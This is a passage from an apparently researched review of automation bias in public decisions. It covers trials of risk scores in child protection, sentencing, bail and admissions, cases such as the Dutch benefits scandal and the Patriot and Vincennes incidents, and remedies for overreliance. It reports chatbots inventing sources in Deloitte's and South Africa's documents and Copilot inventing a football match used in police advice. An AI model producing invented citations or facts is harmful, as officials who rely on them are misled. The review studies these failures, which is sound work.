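To measure harm, Grimon and Mills used hospital records from the whole state to build an index of six kinds of visit that can indicate abuse or neglect, such as injuries, exposure to drugs and avoidable emergency visits. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations. Children who went into foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than the rest, so the effect was about a ninth of that gap. Hospital admissions with injuries fell by 21%, from about 0.17 per child to 0.13. The share of children in the worst 1% of the harm index fell from about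 1.5% to 0.6%.

The evidence for these effects is good but not overwhelming. The result for the index is barely significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.046). All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of the declines is significant alone, including the one for injuries (p = 0.068). The result for the worst 1% is stronger (p = 0.004), but Grimon and Mills had not planned that analysis in advance. They also dropped 544 children from an earlier draft's sample because the teams handling those cases had not used the tool. That decision is reasonable, but when a p-value is so close to 0.05, such decisions can determine whether the result is significant.

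For 11% of the children whose scores should have been visible, workers tried to see the score but couldn't because the system was temporarily unavailable. Those children fared about the same as the group without scores, which supports the main finding.

### How the teams improved without following the score

When the teams had the score, they chose different children to investigate from among those with the same score, but they did not investigate more families or high-scoring children more often. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%, although they did not normally see the score themselves. The children whom teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards, though the evidence for this is weaker.

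The difference was largest among children with the top score of 20. When teams without the score did not investigate these children, the children's later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.1 when teams had the score. The score seems to have helped teams work out which high-scoring children they could safely leave uninvestigated.

A risk score predicts how likely harm is, but a team needs to know how much harm a visit would prevent. Suppose a team has time for one visit. The first family scores 19, and an investigator was there last month. The chance of serious harm is 20%, and another visit would reduce it to 19%. The second family scores 8, but the caller reports something new. The chance of harm is 10%, and a visit would reduce it to 4%. The team should visit the second family, even if the score is perfectly accurate. In the trial, 30% of the children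 with the highest score had already been investigated within the previous year.

The decision to investigate also depends on the allegation itself. Colorado law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history, and a long history does not justify an investigation if the new report doesn't describe abuse or neglect. Workers had practised on examples like these before the trial. They knew what the score left out, and at the end of the trial their supervisors still correctly described it as a summary of family history.

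The teams' notes suggest how the score helped. Teams with the score were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". The benefits came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. But the researchers can't rule out that the score just reminded workers to think about the past, as any number might have.

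### Workers alone, with the score, and the score alone

Without the score, Black children with below-median risk were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar risk, but with the score the two rates were close. The size of this change is very uncertain because the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had little more than 20 children.

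Without the score, the harm index was also higher for Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children than for others. Access to the score appeared to shrink these gaps by 50–80%, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills have since traced to an error in their use of a statistics program.

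The law did not allow the algorithm to decide alone, so no group in the trial tested this. Grimon and Mills instead simulated it by choosing the 30% of children with the highest scores. Outcomes are also missing in this comparison, because nobody knows how much a visit would have helped children whom the algorithm would have picked but the workers did not. Grimon and Mills therefore tried a range of values. They also assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that the children whom only the workers picked would have been just as well off without a visit.

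| Who decides | Later harm to children | Who gets investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Workers alone | Baseline | Black children about 20 points more often than others |
| Workers with the score | 0.05 standard deviations lower | A smaller racial gap |
| The score alone (simulated) | Lower than with workers alone, but probably not as low as with both | More Hispanic and low-income children than workers alone would choose |

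The difference in harm between the last two rows is not statistically significant, so the trial's evidence that human oversight made children safer is weaker than its evidence that oversight made investigations fairer. The algorithm was also deliberately narrow and could not read the allegation, so workers might add less to a system that could.

### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia courts began using a tool that scored people convicted of nonviolent felonies on their risk of reoffending. The tool recommended an alternative to prison or jail for those with low scores. Judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations, according to *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019).

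The recommendations still affected sentencing. People who scored just low enough to receive one were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than people who just missed the cutoff, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Across all nonviolent offenders, though, judges locked up about as many people as before, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

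Much of the explanation lies in how judges treated young defendants. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so young defendants received high scores. But judges have traditionally been lenient with them because they consider the young less to blame. After the tool was introduced, young defendants became 4 points more likely to be locked up relative to older ones, compared with the 15 points expected if judges had fully followed the tool. In Green and Chen's laboratory study, by contrast, other considerations counted for less in bail decisions when participants saw risk scores.

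Young defendants therefore gained from the overrides. White defendants may have gained too. In the courts where the tool had most influence, racial disparities grew, partly because judges were more often lenient towards high-scoring white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same score. Statewide, Stevenson and Doleac found no effect on racial disparities, though they could not rule out a moderate one. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that strict compliance would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. Whether the judges were right to depart from the tool therefore depends partly on values.

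Virginia's sentencing commission designed its sex-offender tool only to permit longer sentences for people with high scores, yet sentences became shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient, since they could point to it if the person reoffended. Albright offers a similar explanation for the behaviour of Kentucky's bail judges. A legislature that introduces a tool to carry out its policy may get nearly the opposite if the officials who use it have other priorities.

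### Bail judges who beat the algorithm, and those who did not

Angelova and colleagues examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode 12% of an algorithm's recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of its recommendations to detain one. In 100 typical cases, they detained about 10 people against the algorithm's advice and released about 9 against it.

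Angelova and colleagues separated skill from leniency by comparing each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been rearrested if the algorithm had chosen which 85% to release. A lenient judge who agreed with the algorithm about who was riskiest would have the same rate of missed court dates and rearrests as the algorithm, even after overriding it often.

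By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the rate of missed court dates and new arrests was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, or about 300 extra incidents a year. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen people at random, though the margin of error runs from roughly 40% to nearly 100%.

The study's estimates also suggest that judges may have jailed people who were safer than the ones they released. About 15.9% of released defendants got into trouble, but Angelova and colleagues estimate that the rate would have been only 14.7% if judges had released everyone, and they conclude that judges could lower the rate by doing so. The number of incidents would still rise. Out of 1,000 defendants, the judges released about 830, of whom 132 got into trouble. Releasing all 1,000 would bring the total to about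 147. The extra 15 would come from the 170 detainees, a rate of about 9%. This rests on a small difference between two estimates, and the detainees could have been somewhat riskier than the people released.

The other 10% of judges, about six people, did better than the algorithm. They had similar experience to their colleagues and overrode the algorithm about as often, in similar cases, but they differed in how they used information it lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the less accurate judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges were also harsher on defendants from out of state, although an out-of-state address predicts little, and they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases after hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent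 crime.

The better judges also tended to treat white and non-white defendants with the same risk more similarly. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. With only 62 judges, these comparisons are suggestive at most.

An earlier study by Kleinberg and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, used similar methods. It found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk, apparently because they gave too much weight to the current charge. In simulations, an algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. But the algorithm made the decisions in these simulations, and in practice judges can ignore it.

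### Whether the tools have changed results in court

The most cited summary of real-world effects is *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention, Post-Conviction Placements* (Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 22 studies covering 1.4 million people. Introducing a risk tool was associated with fewer people in custody (an odds ratio of 0.63) and slightly less reoffending (0.85). If 40% of people had been in custody before, an odds ratio of 0.63 would reduce that to about 30%.

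However, neither result remained significant when Viljoen and colleagues removed the studies with a high risk of bias. They had accepted studies of any design because they expected randomised trials to be scarce. States sometimes adopt these tools as part of a wider effort to reduce incarceration, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the tool's effects from those of everything else the state did.

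Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more weight on the first randomised trial in a courtroom, which covered 1,891 cases. Decisions matched the algorithm's recommendation 70% of the time when it was available, but showing the recommendation made no significant difference to the number of mistakes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi infer that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. The trial gives limited support for such a broad conclusion because it evaluated only one judge, as Grimon and Mills point out.

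Ben-Michael and colleagues later analyzed the trial and found that the algorithm made more errors than the judge, mostly by recommending cash bail for people who would not have reoffended. Deferring to the algorithm more would therefore have made that judge's decisions worse, whereas it would have improved the decisions of most judges in the city Angelova and colleagues studied.

### Admissions officers and a score that varied by chance

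Bail and sentencing studies depend on an outcome, such as a new arrest, that shows whether a decision was sound. Many political decisions have no such outcome. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, avoided this problem by asking only whether a different score would have led to a different decision.

Lee and colleagues worked with a selective American university that showed its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant. They built two models that were about equally accurate but were trained on slightly different years of data. The models gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants, and those scores differed by about two points on average. The researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers saw, so some applicants got a better score by luck.

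Among applicants whose two scores differed, the admission rate was only 0.42 percentage points higher when the higher score happened to be shown, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Larger gaps between the scores did not produce consistently larger effects. In contrast, recruiters in the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues copied slanted AI advice.

Lee and colleagues can rule out effects larger than about one percentage point, but a one-point effect would still matter to applicants. Only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so an increase of one point would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter.

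Lee and colleagues offer two explanations for the small effect. The officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have taken it seriously but treated a small difference as meaningless. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct. The university also presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, and officers had essays and reference letters to read. The score might have had more effect if it had come with a recommendation or replaced the reading.

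### Private knowledge or returning bias

People who defend human discretion argue that professionals have knowledge that an algorithm lacks. The Colorado trial supports them, and so do two studies of child-protection hotlines that Lee and colleagues summarise. In one, workers were less likely to follow the tool when it showed them a wrong risk score, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. In the other, workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reduced the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates to 9%, compared with 20% under the algorithm alone.

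The opposing argument is that discretion brings back the errors and prejudices that the tool was supposed to remove. Most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study fit this account, as does Albright's earlier work on Kentucky. According to Lee and colleagues, Albright found that judges overrode the recommended default to impose harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. Angelova and colleagues also cite research on hiring in which the managers who most often overrode recommendations ended up with worse employees.

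Both accounts are true of some people in some places, and the differences between the settings suggest when each is more likely. The Colorado workers had specific, relevant information, the new allegation, and knew that the score omitted it. They discussed each case until they all agreed. The bail judges usually decided alone, from a report, before the hearing began. Much of their extra information, such as a defendant's address, did little to help predict behaviour. But no study varied these conditions while holding the rest constant. Colorado's larger teams seemed to achieve somewhat fairer results with the score, although team size was not randomly assigned.

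Legislators have plenty of private knowledge, including what constituents have told them and what their colleagues will accept, but they also have private interests. If a member rejects an AI system's estimate of a hospital merger's effects, the decision would count as an override whether the member knows that the nearest alternative is about to close or is thinking of a donor who owns the hospital.

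### Why override rates are hard to interpret

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest judges rely too much on algorithms, and they find the declining influence of Virginia's tool reassuring. However, an override rate, even a high one, cannot establish whether automation bias is present.

A judge can agree with a recommendation without being influenced by it. In the courtroom trial, the judge's decisions matched the algorithm's advice in 70% of cases. If 65% would have matched without the judge seeing the advice, the advice may have had very little effect.

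People who often reject recommendations can still be influenced by them. The bail judges rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain, yet their release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain. Defendants just above and below that score differed little in risk, so the recommendation itself probably swayed the judges in many of these cases.

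The override rate also depends on how researchers classify decisions. Angelova and colleagues counted defendants as detained if they stayed in jail because they couldn't pay bail. When the algorithm recommended release and the judge set bail, the decision therefore counted as following the advice if the defendant paid and as an override if the defendant couldn't, even if the judge had expected the defendant to pay.

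Most importantly, the override rate does not measure whether the official or the advice was right. The two imaginary officials each followed 90% of their advice, but one made far more errors than the other.

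## Cases in which officials relied on or rejected a machine

A case counts as automation bias only if the machine's output was wrong, contrary evidence was available, and the official followed the output because it came from the machine. The records of most well-known cases show that something was wrong and that someone could have noticed, but they seldom show why the official followed the output.

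Suppose a minister ends a grant after reading an AI summary that calls the programme a failure, although an evaluation on the minister's desk found that it worked. The minister may have trusted the AI, wanted to end the grant anyway, been following orders to cut spending, or believed that an aide wrote the summary. A real case can't be repeated like an experiment, so investigators have to infer the reason from documents, timing and what people say afterwards.

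### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros in childcare benefit, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the authority's risk model, which scored applications by how likely they were to contain inaccuracies. A high score did not establish that anyone had cheated. The model counted dual nationality as a risk factor.

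A first parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had all played a role, according to DutchNews' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). A second inquiry held 40 hearings, and its report, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), puts much of the blame on the law, which erased the distinction between fraud and small mistakes and exposed families to large repayments. The legislature had also limited people's access to justice, and administrative courts ignored devastating results they knew about. Budget rules made recovering benefits an incentive to look for more fraud, even where there was none. Members of parliament passed the laws, failed to fix them and pushed for a tougher line.

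The inquiry also criticised risk-based checks for making some groups more likely to come under suspicion, and agencies for making the harm worse by sharing "unsubstantiated risk scores".

The model affected how many families were caught, while the law determined what happened to them. If officials checked 1,000 families at random, they might find 100 with a small mistake in their paperwork. If a risk model chose the 1,000 families, they might find 300. Under a law that treats every mistake as fraud, the model would triple the number of families in trouble, even though it was right about each of them, and a more accurate model would do more harm. Under a law that only corrected mistakes, the same model might do very little harm.

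An official who demanded repayment because the law required it was not deferring to a machine. Automation bias could have affected an earlier step, if staff took a high score as a sign of fraud and stopped looking at the parents' evidence. The inquiry's criticism of the scores is consistent with this, but does not establish how much weight individual officials gave them.

The number of victims of the benefits scandal is disputed. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, based on seven sources and internal documents, that the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026).

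The British Post Office scandal is a clearer example of automation bias, although it did not involve AI. A faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 postmasters, who ran local branches. Kahn and colleagues argue in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that the system's users accepted its errors despite substantial contrary evidence, preferring the unlikely explanation that hundreds of postmasters were thieves. A researcher they quote blames a gross failure of management rather than the technology.

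### Invented sources in official documents

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system that enforces welfare recipients' obligations. Deloitte's report, dated July 2025, cited two books by the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist. According to *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025), Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at Crawford's university, noticed one of them because it sounded preposterous and was outside her field.

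Deloitte explained the error in a letter published in the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084*. Near the end of the project, its staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house AI tool to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. Deloitte had trained them to check AI output against the sources, but their review caught only some of the errors.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* show that the department learned of the problem from a journalist and asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587. Deloitte maintained that its findings were unaffected. But the journalist also pointed to a real article that Deloitte had cited under a false title to justify a principle of system design. According to the journalist, the article actually argued against excessive conditions on welfare. An error like that can mislead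 readers about the evidence even if the recommendation is sound.

A simple library search would have exposed the invented books. Deloitte's staff may have trusted the tool because completing citations seemed like clerical work, though they might have checked a junior colleague's footnotes just as loosely. The department's officials had approved AI for analysing computer code, but nobody had told them that a chatbot had worked on the references, so they were relying on Deloitte rather than on a machine.

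In April 2026 South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew a draft national policy on AI after the news site News24 found fictitious articles among the draft's sources. The cabinet had already approved the draft for public comment. Malatsi called unverified AI citations "the most plausible explanation", according to TimesLIVE's *Minister Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy* (2026). iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* reports that a civil rights group counted at least six invented sources out of 67. Nobody has shown that any of the invented sources changed a minister's mind.

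False citations can also follow a decision instead of causing it. In August 2026 the US judge Christopher Cooper blocked new rules for federal grants to prevent teenage pregnancy, which favoured abstinence and "body literacy". HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026) reports that, of seven articles the health department cited, two appeared to be invented and three were not in the journals named. Cooper called such references a hallmark of AI but did not find that the department had used it, as 24sata's *Nova sramota Kennedyjeva ministarstva* notes.

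The administration had its own reasons for the change. In its budget, it accused the existing programmes of promoting "radical leftist ideology", according to Common Dreams' *Federal Judge Blocks Trump and RFK Effort to Get More Teens Pregnant*. If officials chose the policy before asking a chatbot for supporting studies, the chatbot did not lead them to it.

### A football match that never happened

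In October 2025 a safety group convened by Birmingham City Council decided that fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv could not attend a match against Aston Villa. The members, who included elected councillors, relied mainly on advice from West Midlands Police, which cited disorder around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam a year earlier. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of police forces, later compared the police's claims with the evidence. The table gives examples from Cooke (2026), *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*.

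| What the police wrote | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into a river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said they deployed 1,200, and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
| Maccabi's last match in Britain was against West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |

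The West Ham match, which came from Microsoft's Copilot, attracted the most attention. It cannot have caused the ban, because the police first mentioned it in a report dated eight days after the ban. It could only have influenced the group when it reconsidered the decision.

Other AI output may have mattered more. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) found that a police letter sent six days before the ban contained some claims from an AI search, though it does not identify exactly which. The police wrote the letter because the group's chair had asked for a clearer reason to exclude away fans. They already preferred a ban, so unless officers had run the search earlier, AI probably reinforced that view rather than prompting it.

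The police had contrary evidence, because they had reviewed official Dutch reports that recorded who went into the canal. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the advice, meaning that the police gave too much weight to information that fitted their expectations. This resembles selective adherence. If officers would have doubted a Copilot answer that made Maccabi's fans look harmless, they were trusting their own opinion more than the machine.

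The use of Copilot was unauthorised, and hardly anyone further up knew that AI was involved. In December the chief constable told MPs that the false match came from "social media scraping". In January the chief constable told them that the force did not use AI, but corrected this in a letter six days later. The committee criticised the safety group for not challenging the police's evidence enough. The group's members could have checked the claims against public reports, but they had no reason to look for the kinds of mistakes that chatbots make.

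### Patriot and the *Vincennes*

The US Army's Patriot missile-defence system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In one, coalition forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system, so that incident is not evidence about trust in Patriot. In the other two, Patriot wrongly classified coalition aircraft as threats, and three people died. In some of the incidents, a human operator had to approve the launch and did so.

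Kahn and colleagues offer better evidence of the operators' reasons than exists for most cases. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, training emphasised "rote drills" over judgment, and the Patriot system had done well in the 1991 Gulf War. Operators learned to react quickly and trust the system. However, this evidence is about Patriot crews in general, not the particular people who approved the launches.

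It is less clear how much contrary evidence the operators could have used. They could check an aircraft's speed, location and identification signals, but had very little time. A crew that fires because it was trained to trust the system is also partly following orders. In its review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a series of human and machine failures.

In 1988 the AEGIS combat system on an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing. The crew instead reported a military aircraft descending and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people on Iran Air Flight 655.

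It is unclear whether this was algorithm aversion, because two accounts differ on how the crew treated the correct information. Kahn and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the crew "did not seem to recognize" it, but in the 2026 West Point study, Kahn and colleagues wrote that the crew rejected it. If the crew did not take in the information, they cannot have dismissed it out of distrust. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship the year before, so stress and the expectation of an attack could explain why the crew either missed or rejected the information.

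Kahn et al. (2024) also argue that Navy training favoured human judgment over the system. One of their main pieces of evidence is a manual warning sailors that the identification equipment may be faulty. But the manual dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it is weak evidence of how this crew had learned to treat AEGIS.

### Targets in Gaza and Iran

The Israeli army has used a system called Lavender to search databases for suspected militants in Gaza and recommend targets. Early press reports described officers approving some of its recommendations after about 20 seconds. In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues call the claim that reviewers had only seconds "likely incorrect". They attribute how the army used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted, citing a 2024 article by Dwoskin. This is an important possibility, but one article does not settle the dispute.

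Suppose commanders order officers to approve everyone whom the system rates at least 80% likely to be a militant. If the ratings are accurate, 20 of every 100 people rated at exactly 80% are not militants. An officer who approves them all in 20 seconds each is applying the commanders' threshold, and responsibility for those 20 people lies mainly with whoever chose it. The officer would show automation bias by ignoring evidence that a particular person was a civilian, or by not looking for such evidence, when they could have, because the system had already rated the person a likely militant. A 20-second review could occur with or without automation bias, although it leaves little time to find such evidence.

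The United States used Maven, an AI targeting system made by Palantir, in the war that it and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. According to Kahn and colleagues, before the war an Army unit using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. But this also leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

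A strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), described press accounts in which US officials blamed old intelligence, unheeded warnings and overreliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir's Maven system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know whether Claude had played any part and said a human makes the final decision.

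Neither company's statement rules out automation bias. People can rely too much on software that works as designed, for example if it passes on an old record that lists a school as a military building. And a human's final decision is where automation bias occurs.

By 26 November the Pentagon had not published its findings. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether Maven recommended the school as a target, who reviewed the target, or whether that person saw the warnings. The strike would meet all the conditions for automation bias if officials ignored the warnings because they trusted the software, but it might not if they never received the warnings or were under pressure to approve targets quickly.

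### What a resemblance can prove

In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs that varied by country. Observers worked out a formula that produced the rates, which essentially divided the US trade deficit in goods with a country by US goods imports from that country, then halved the result. If the United States bought $100 billion of goods from a country and sold it $60 billion, the deficit was 40% of imports and the tariff was 20%.

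Several chatbots gave much the same formula when people asked them how to solve trade deficits, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*. AlgorithmWatch treats the tariffs as an extreme example of chatbots influencing a government, but concedes that the connection can't be proved.

A resemblance is only strong evidence if officials would have been unlikely to reach the same answer by themselves. Suppose, before seeing the formula, someone puts the chance that officials asked a chatbot at 30%. Officials who asked one would use this formula 90% of the time. If 60% of officials working without a chatbot would also have chosen it, because it is a simple way to turn a deficit into a tariff, the chance that they used one rises only to

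(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.39

If only 5% would have chosen it without a chatbot, the chance rises to 0.89. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are unknown. Chatbots are also trained on what economists and officials write, so an official's idea and a chatbot's answer could have come from the same source.

The chatbots' output included warnings that the formula was extremely simplistic and risky. An official who copied the formula and ignored the warnings would have been choosing the part of the output that suited the policy, so even proof that a chatbot supplied the formula would not establish automation bias.

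Prompts and early drafts could show whether an official relied on a chatbot, but governments rarely release them. New Scientist used a freedom of information request to obtain a few ChatGPT prompts written by Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. The British government rejected later, broader requests as "vexatious". Germany's digital ministry told AlgorithmWatch that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had not used chatbots in an official capacity. Wildberger had told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often used them, especially Claude, for one or two hours a day to organise ideas.

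### Why the record is mostly failures

People investigate disasters and embarrassments, but seldom an official who followed good advice, or one who rejected good advice and did slightly worse as a result. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 decisions to show how this could distort a collection of cases.

| What the official did | Decisions | Investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 850 | 0 |
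| Followed wrong advice | 40 | 10 |
| Rejected right advice | 50 | 1 |
| Rejected wrong advice | 60 | 0 |

Officials more often went wrong by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice. But ten of the 11 investigations concern an official who followed a machine's mistake, which makes overreliance look like the main problem. The *Vincennes* is on record because the mistake killed hundreds of people at once. A finance ministry that ignores an accurate forecast and overspends by 2% is unlikely to face an inquiry into why it ignored the forecast.

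For the same reason, we cannot tell from the Patriot deaths how often operators were wrong to trust the system. Kahn and colleagues note that the Army has used it successfully for decades, but there is no comparable investigation of the times when operators were right to trust it or prevented a death by overruling it.

The known cases are also skewed towards mistakes that outsiders can detect. Anyone can use a library catalogue to find out that a book does not exist. An academic caught Deloitte's error, journalists caught South Africa's, and an expert witness checked the US health department's seven articles. All of these appeared in public documents. A chatbot's poor estimate of a policy's cost is much harder to catch in a memo that never leaves the ministry, and it could do more damage.

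Error rates from exposed documents have the same limitation. Researchers found that 26 of the 492 footnotes (about 5%) in a report by the European Union's cybersecurity agency were incorrect, according to iAfrica. That rate comes from one published report and cannot be applied to the private briefings that ministers read.

Hindsight makes contrary evidence look more obvious than it was. Cooke's inspectors had about 200 documents, interviewed 20 people, and knew which claims had already been criticized. The police officers had a few weeks and a mixture of true and false information, although they could have corrected several of their claims by quickly checking the Dutch reports.

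Legislatures may leave even fewer records of how they handled AI advice. If a committee dismisses an AI forecast that a hospital merger will raise prices, and prices then rise, the only record of the forecast may be in an aide's chat history. Nobody outside the office would know that the committee had rejected good advice.

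## Tests of ways to reduce overreliance

Several remedies for overreliance have worked in experiments, but most take time, and some make people reject good advice. The best-supported ones make a machine's answer easy to check or make people think before they see it. Laws and guidelines rely more on awareness, training and human review, for which the evidence is weaker. None of the trials below included legislators.

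### Answering before seeing the advice

An aide who writes down an answer before seeing the AI's advice will notice when the two differ. Researchers call this kind of step a cognitive forcing function because it interrupts automatic acceptance. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews earlier trials, reports that these steps reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did when people made single decisions. But in a trial with 373 participants who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, three such designs failed to reduce the bias, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

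Substantial overreliance also remains when people answer before seeing the AI's advice. The dermatology doctors studied by Chanda and colleagues did so, but when the AI was wrong, they still gave up about a third of their initially correct answers.

Steps that reduce overreliance take time and can lose users' goodwill. In an early experiment with 199 people, users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. A busy office will probably skip such steps if they are optional.

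### Having to justify the decision

People who expect to explain a decision have a reason to look at the evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 and found that participants who had to account for their overall performance or their accuracy showed less automation bias.

Some of the overreliance seen in experiments may occur because participants don't care about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The evidence for it was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work. Accountability may therefore reduce overreliance less among legislators, who already have something at stake, than it did among laboratory participants.

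Requiring people to justify their decisions can also increase overreliance if the rule applies only to overrides. In one of the child-protection hotlines described earlier, workers needed a supervisor's approval to depart from the tool but not to follow it, which made following it easier. An office that wants careful decisions should ask for reasons whether workers follow the tool or override it.

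Officials may also overestimate how much they would be blamed for overriding an algorithm. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy ran two survey experiments on three representative US samples and found no sign that the public blames judges more for departing from an algorithm. Survey respondents are calmer than voters after a notorious crime, so a judge's fear of blame could still be reasonable.

### Explanations that are cheap to check

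*AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when they made checking easier than doing the work again. An aide can check in a minute whether a briefing is right that the exemption for small landlords is in clause 6, but has to work through the economics to check a claim that rents will rise because investment will fall.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested whether a partial explanation might reduce overreliance more than a full one by leaving people some of the reasoning to do. In one study, 264 participants looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. Solutions to both tasks are easy to check once pointed out, unlike most policy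 forecasts.

Explanations can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical review, cites a randomised study in which a systematically biased model made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Explaining the model's output did not fully reverse this loss of accuracy.

### Showing how uncertain the machine is

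People can use a model's confidence scores to decide which answers to check. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which such scores brought users' trust more in line with the model's reliability.

The wording of information about an AI's accuracy also matters. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute report three experiments with a medical theme. In the first, they told participants what percentage of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and stressed either its accuracy or its risk of error. Stressing the risk protected people better from the AI's bias. But "right 90% of the time" and "wrong 10% of the time" mean the same thing, so stressing the risk may just make people warier of all advice, good or bad.

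Another option is for the AI to describe the situation without recommending an action. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people whether to send medical or police help to someone in a mental health crisis. A biased AI's recommendations made both groups choose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased. But these participants were also unbiased without AI, so they could have done just as well by ignoring the flags. A test with useful advice would show whether people benefit less from flags than from recommendations.

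### Training

Training is the most popular remedy but one of the least tested. Kahn and colleagues recommend it, along with better design and procedures, on the basis of case studies. The West Point cadets' results are consistent with a benefit from military training, but skill at the task could also explain them. Doctors with 20 hours of AI training still made worse diagnoses after flawed advice. No randomised trial seems to have compared trained and untrained officials.

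The content of training probably matters more than its length. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs, which a general lecture on AI will not do. The sepsis review proposes drills in which trainees sometimes receive deliberately wrong AI advice. Drills should also include correct advice that looks odd, or trainees may learn only to reject the AI's advice.

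### A second source

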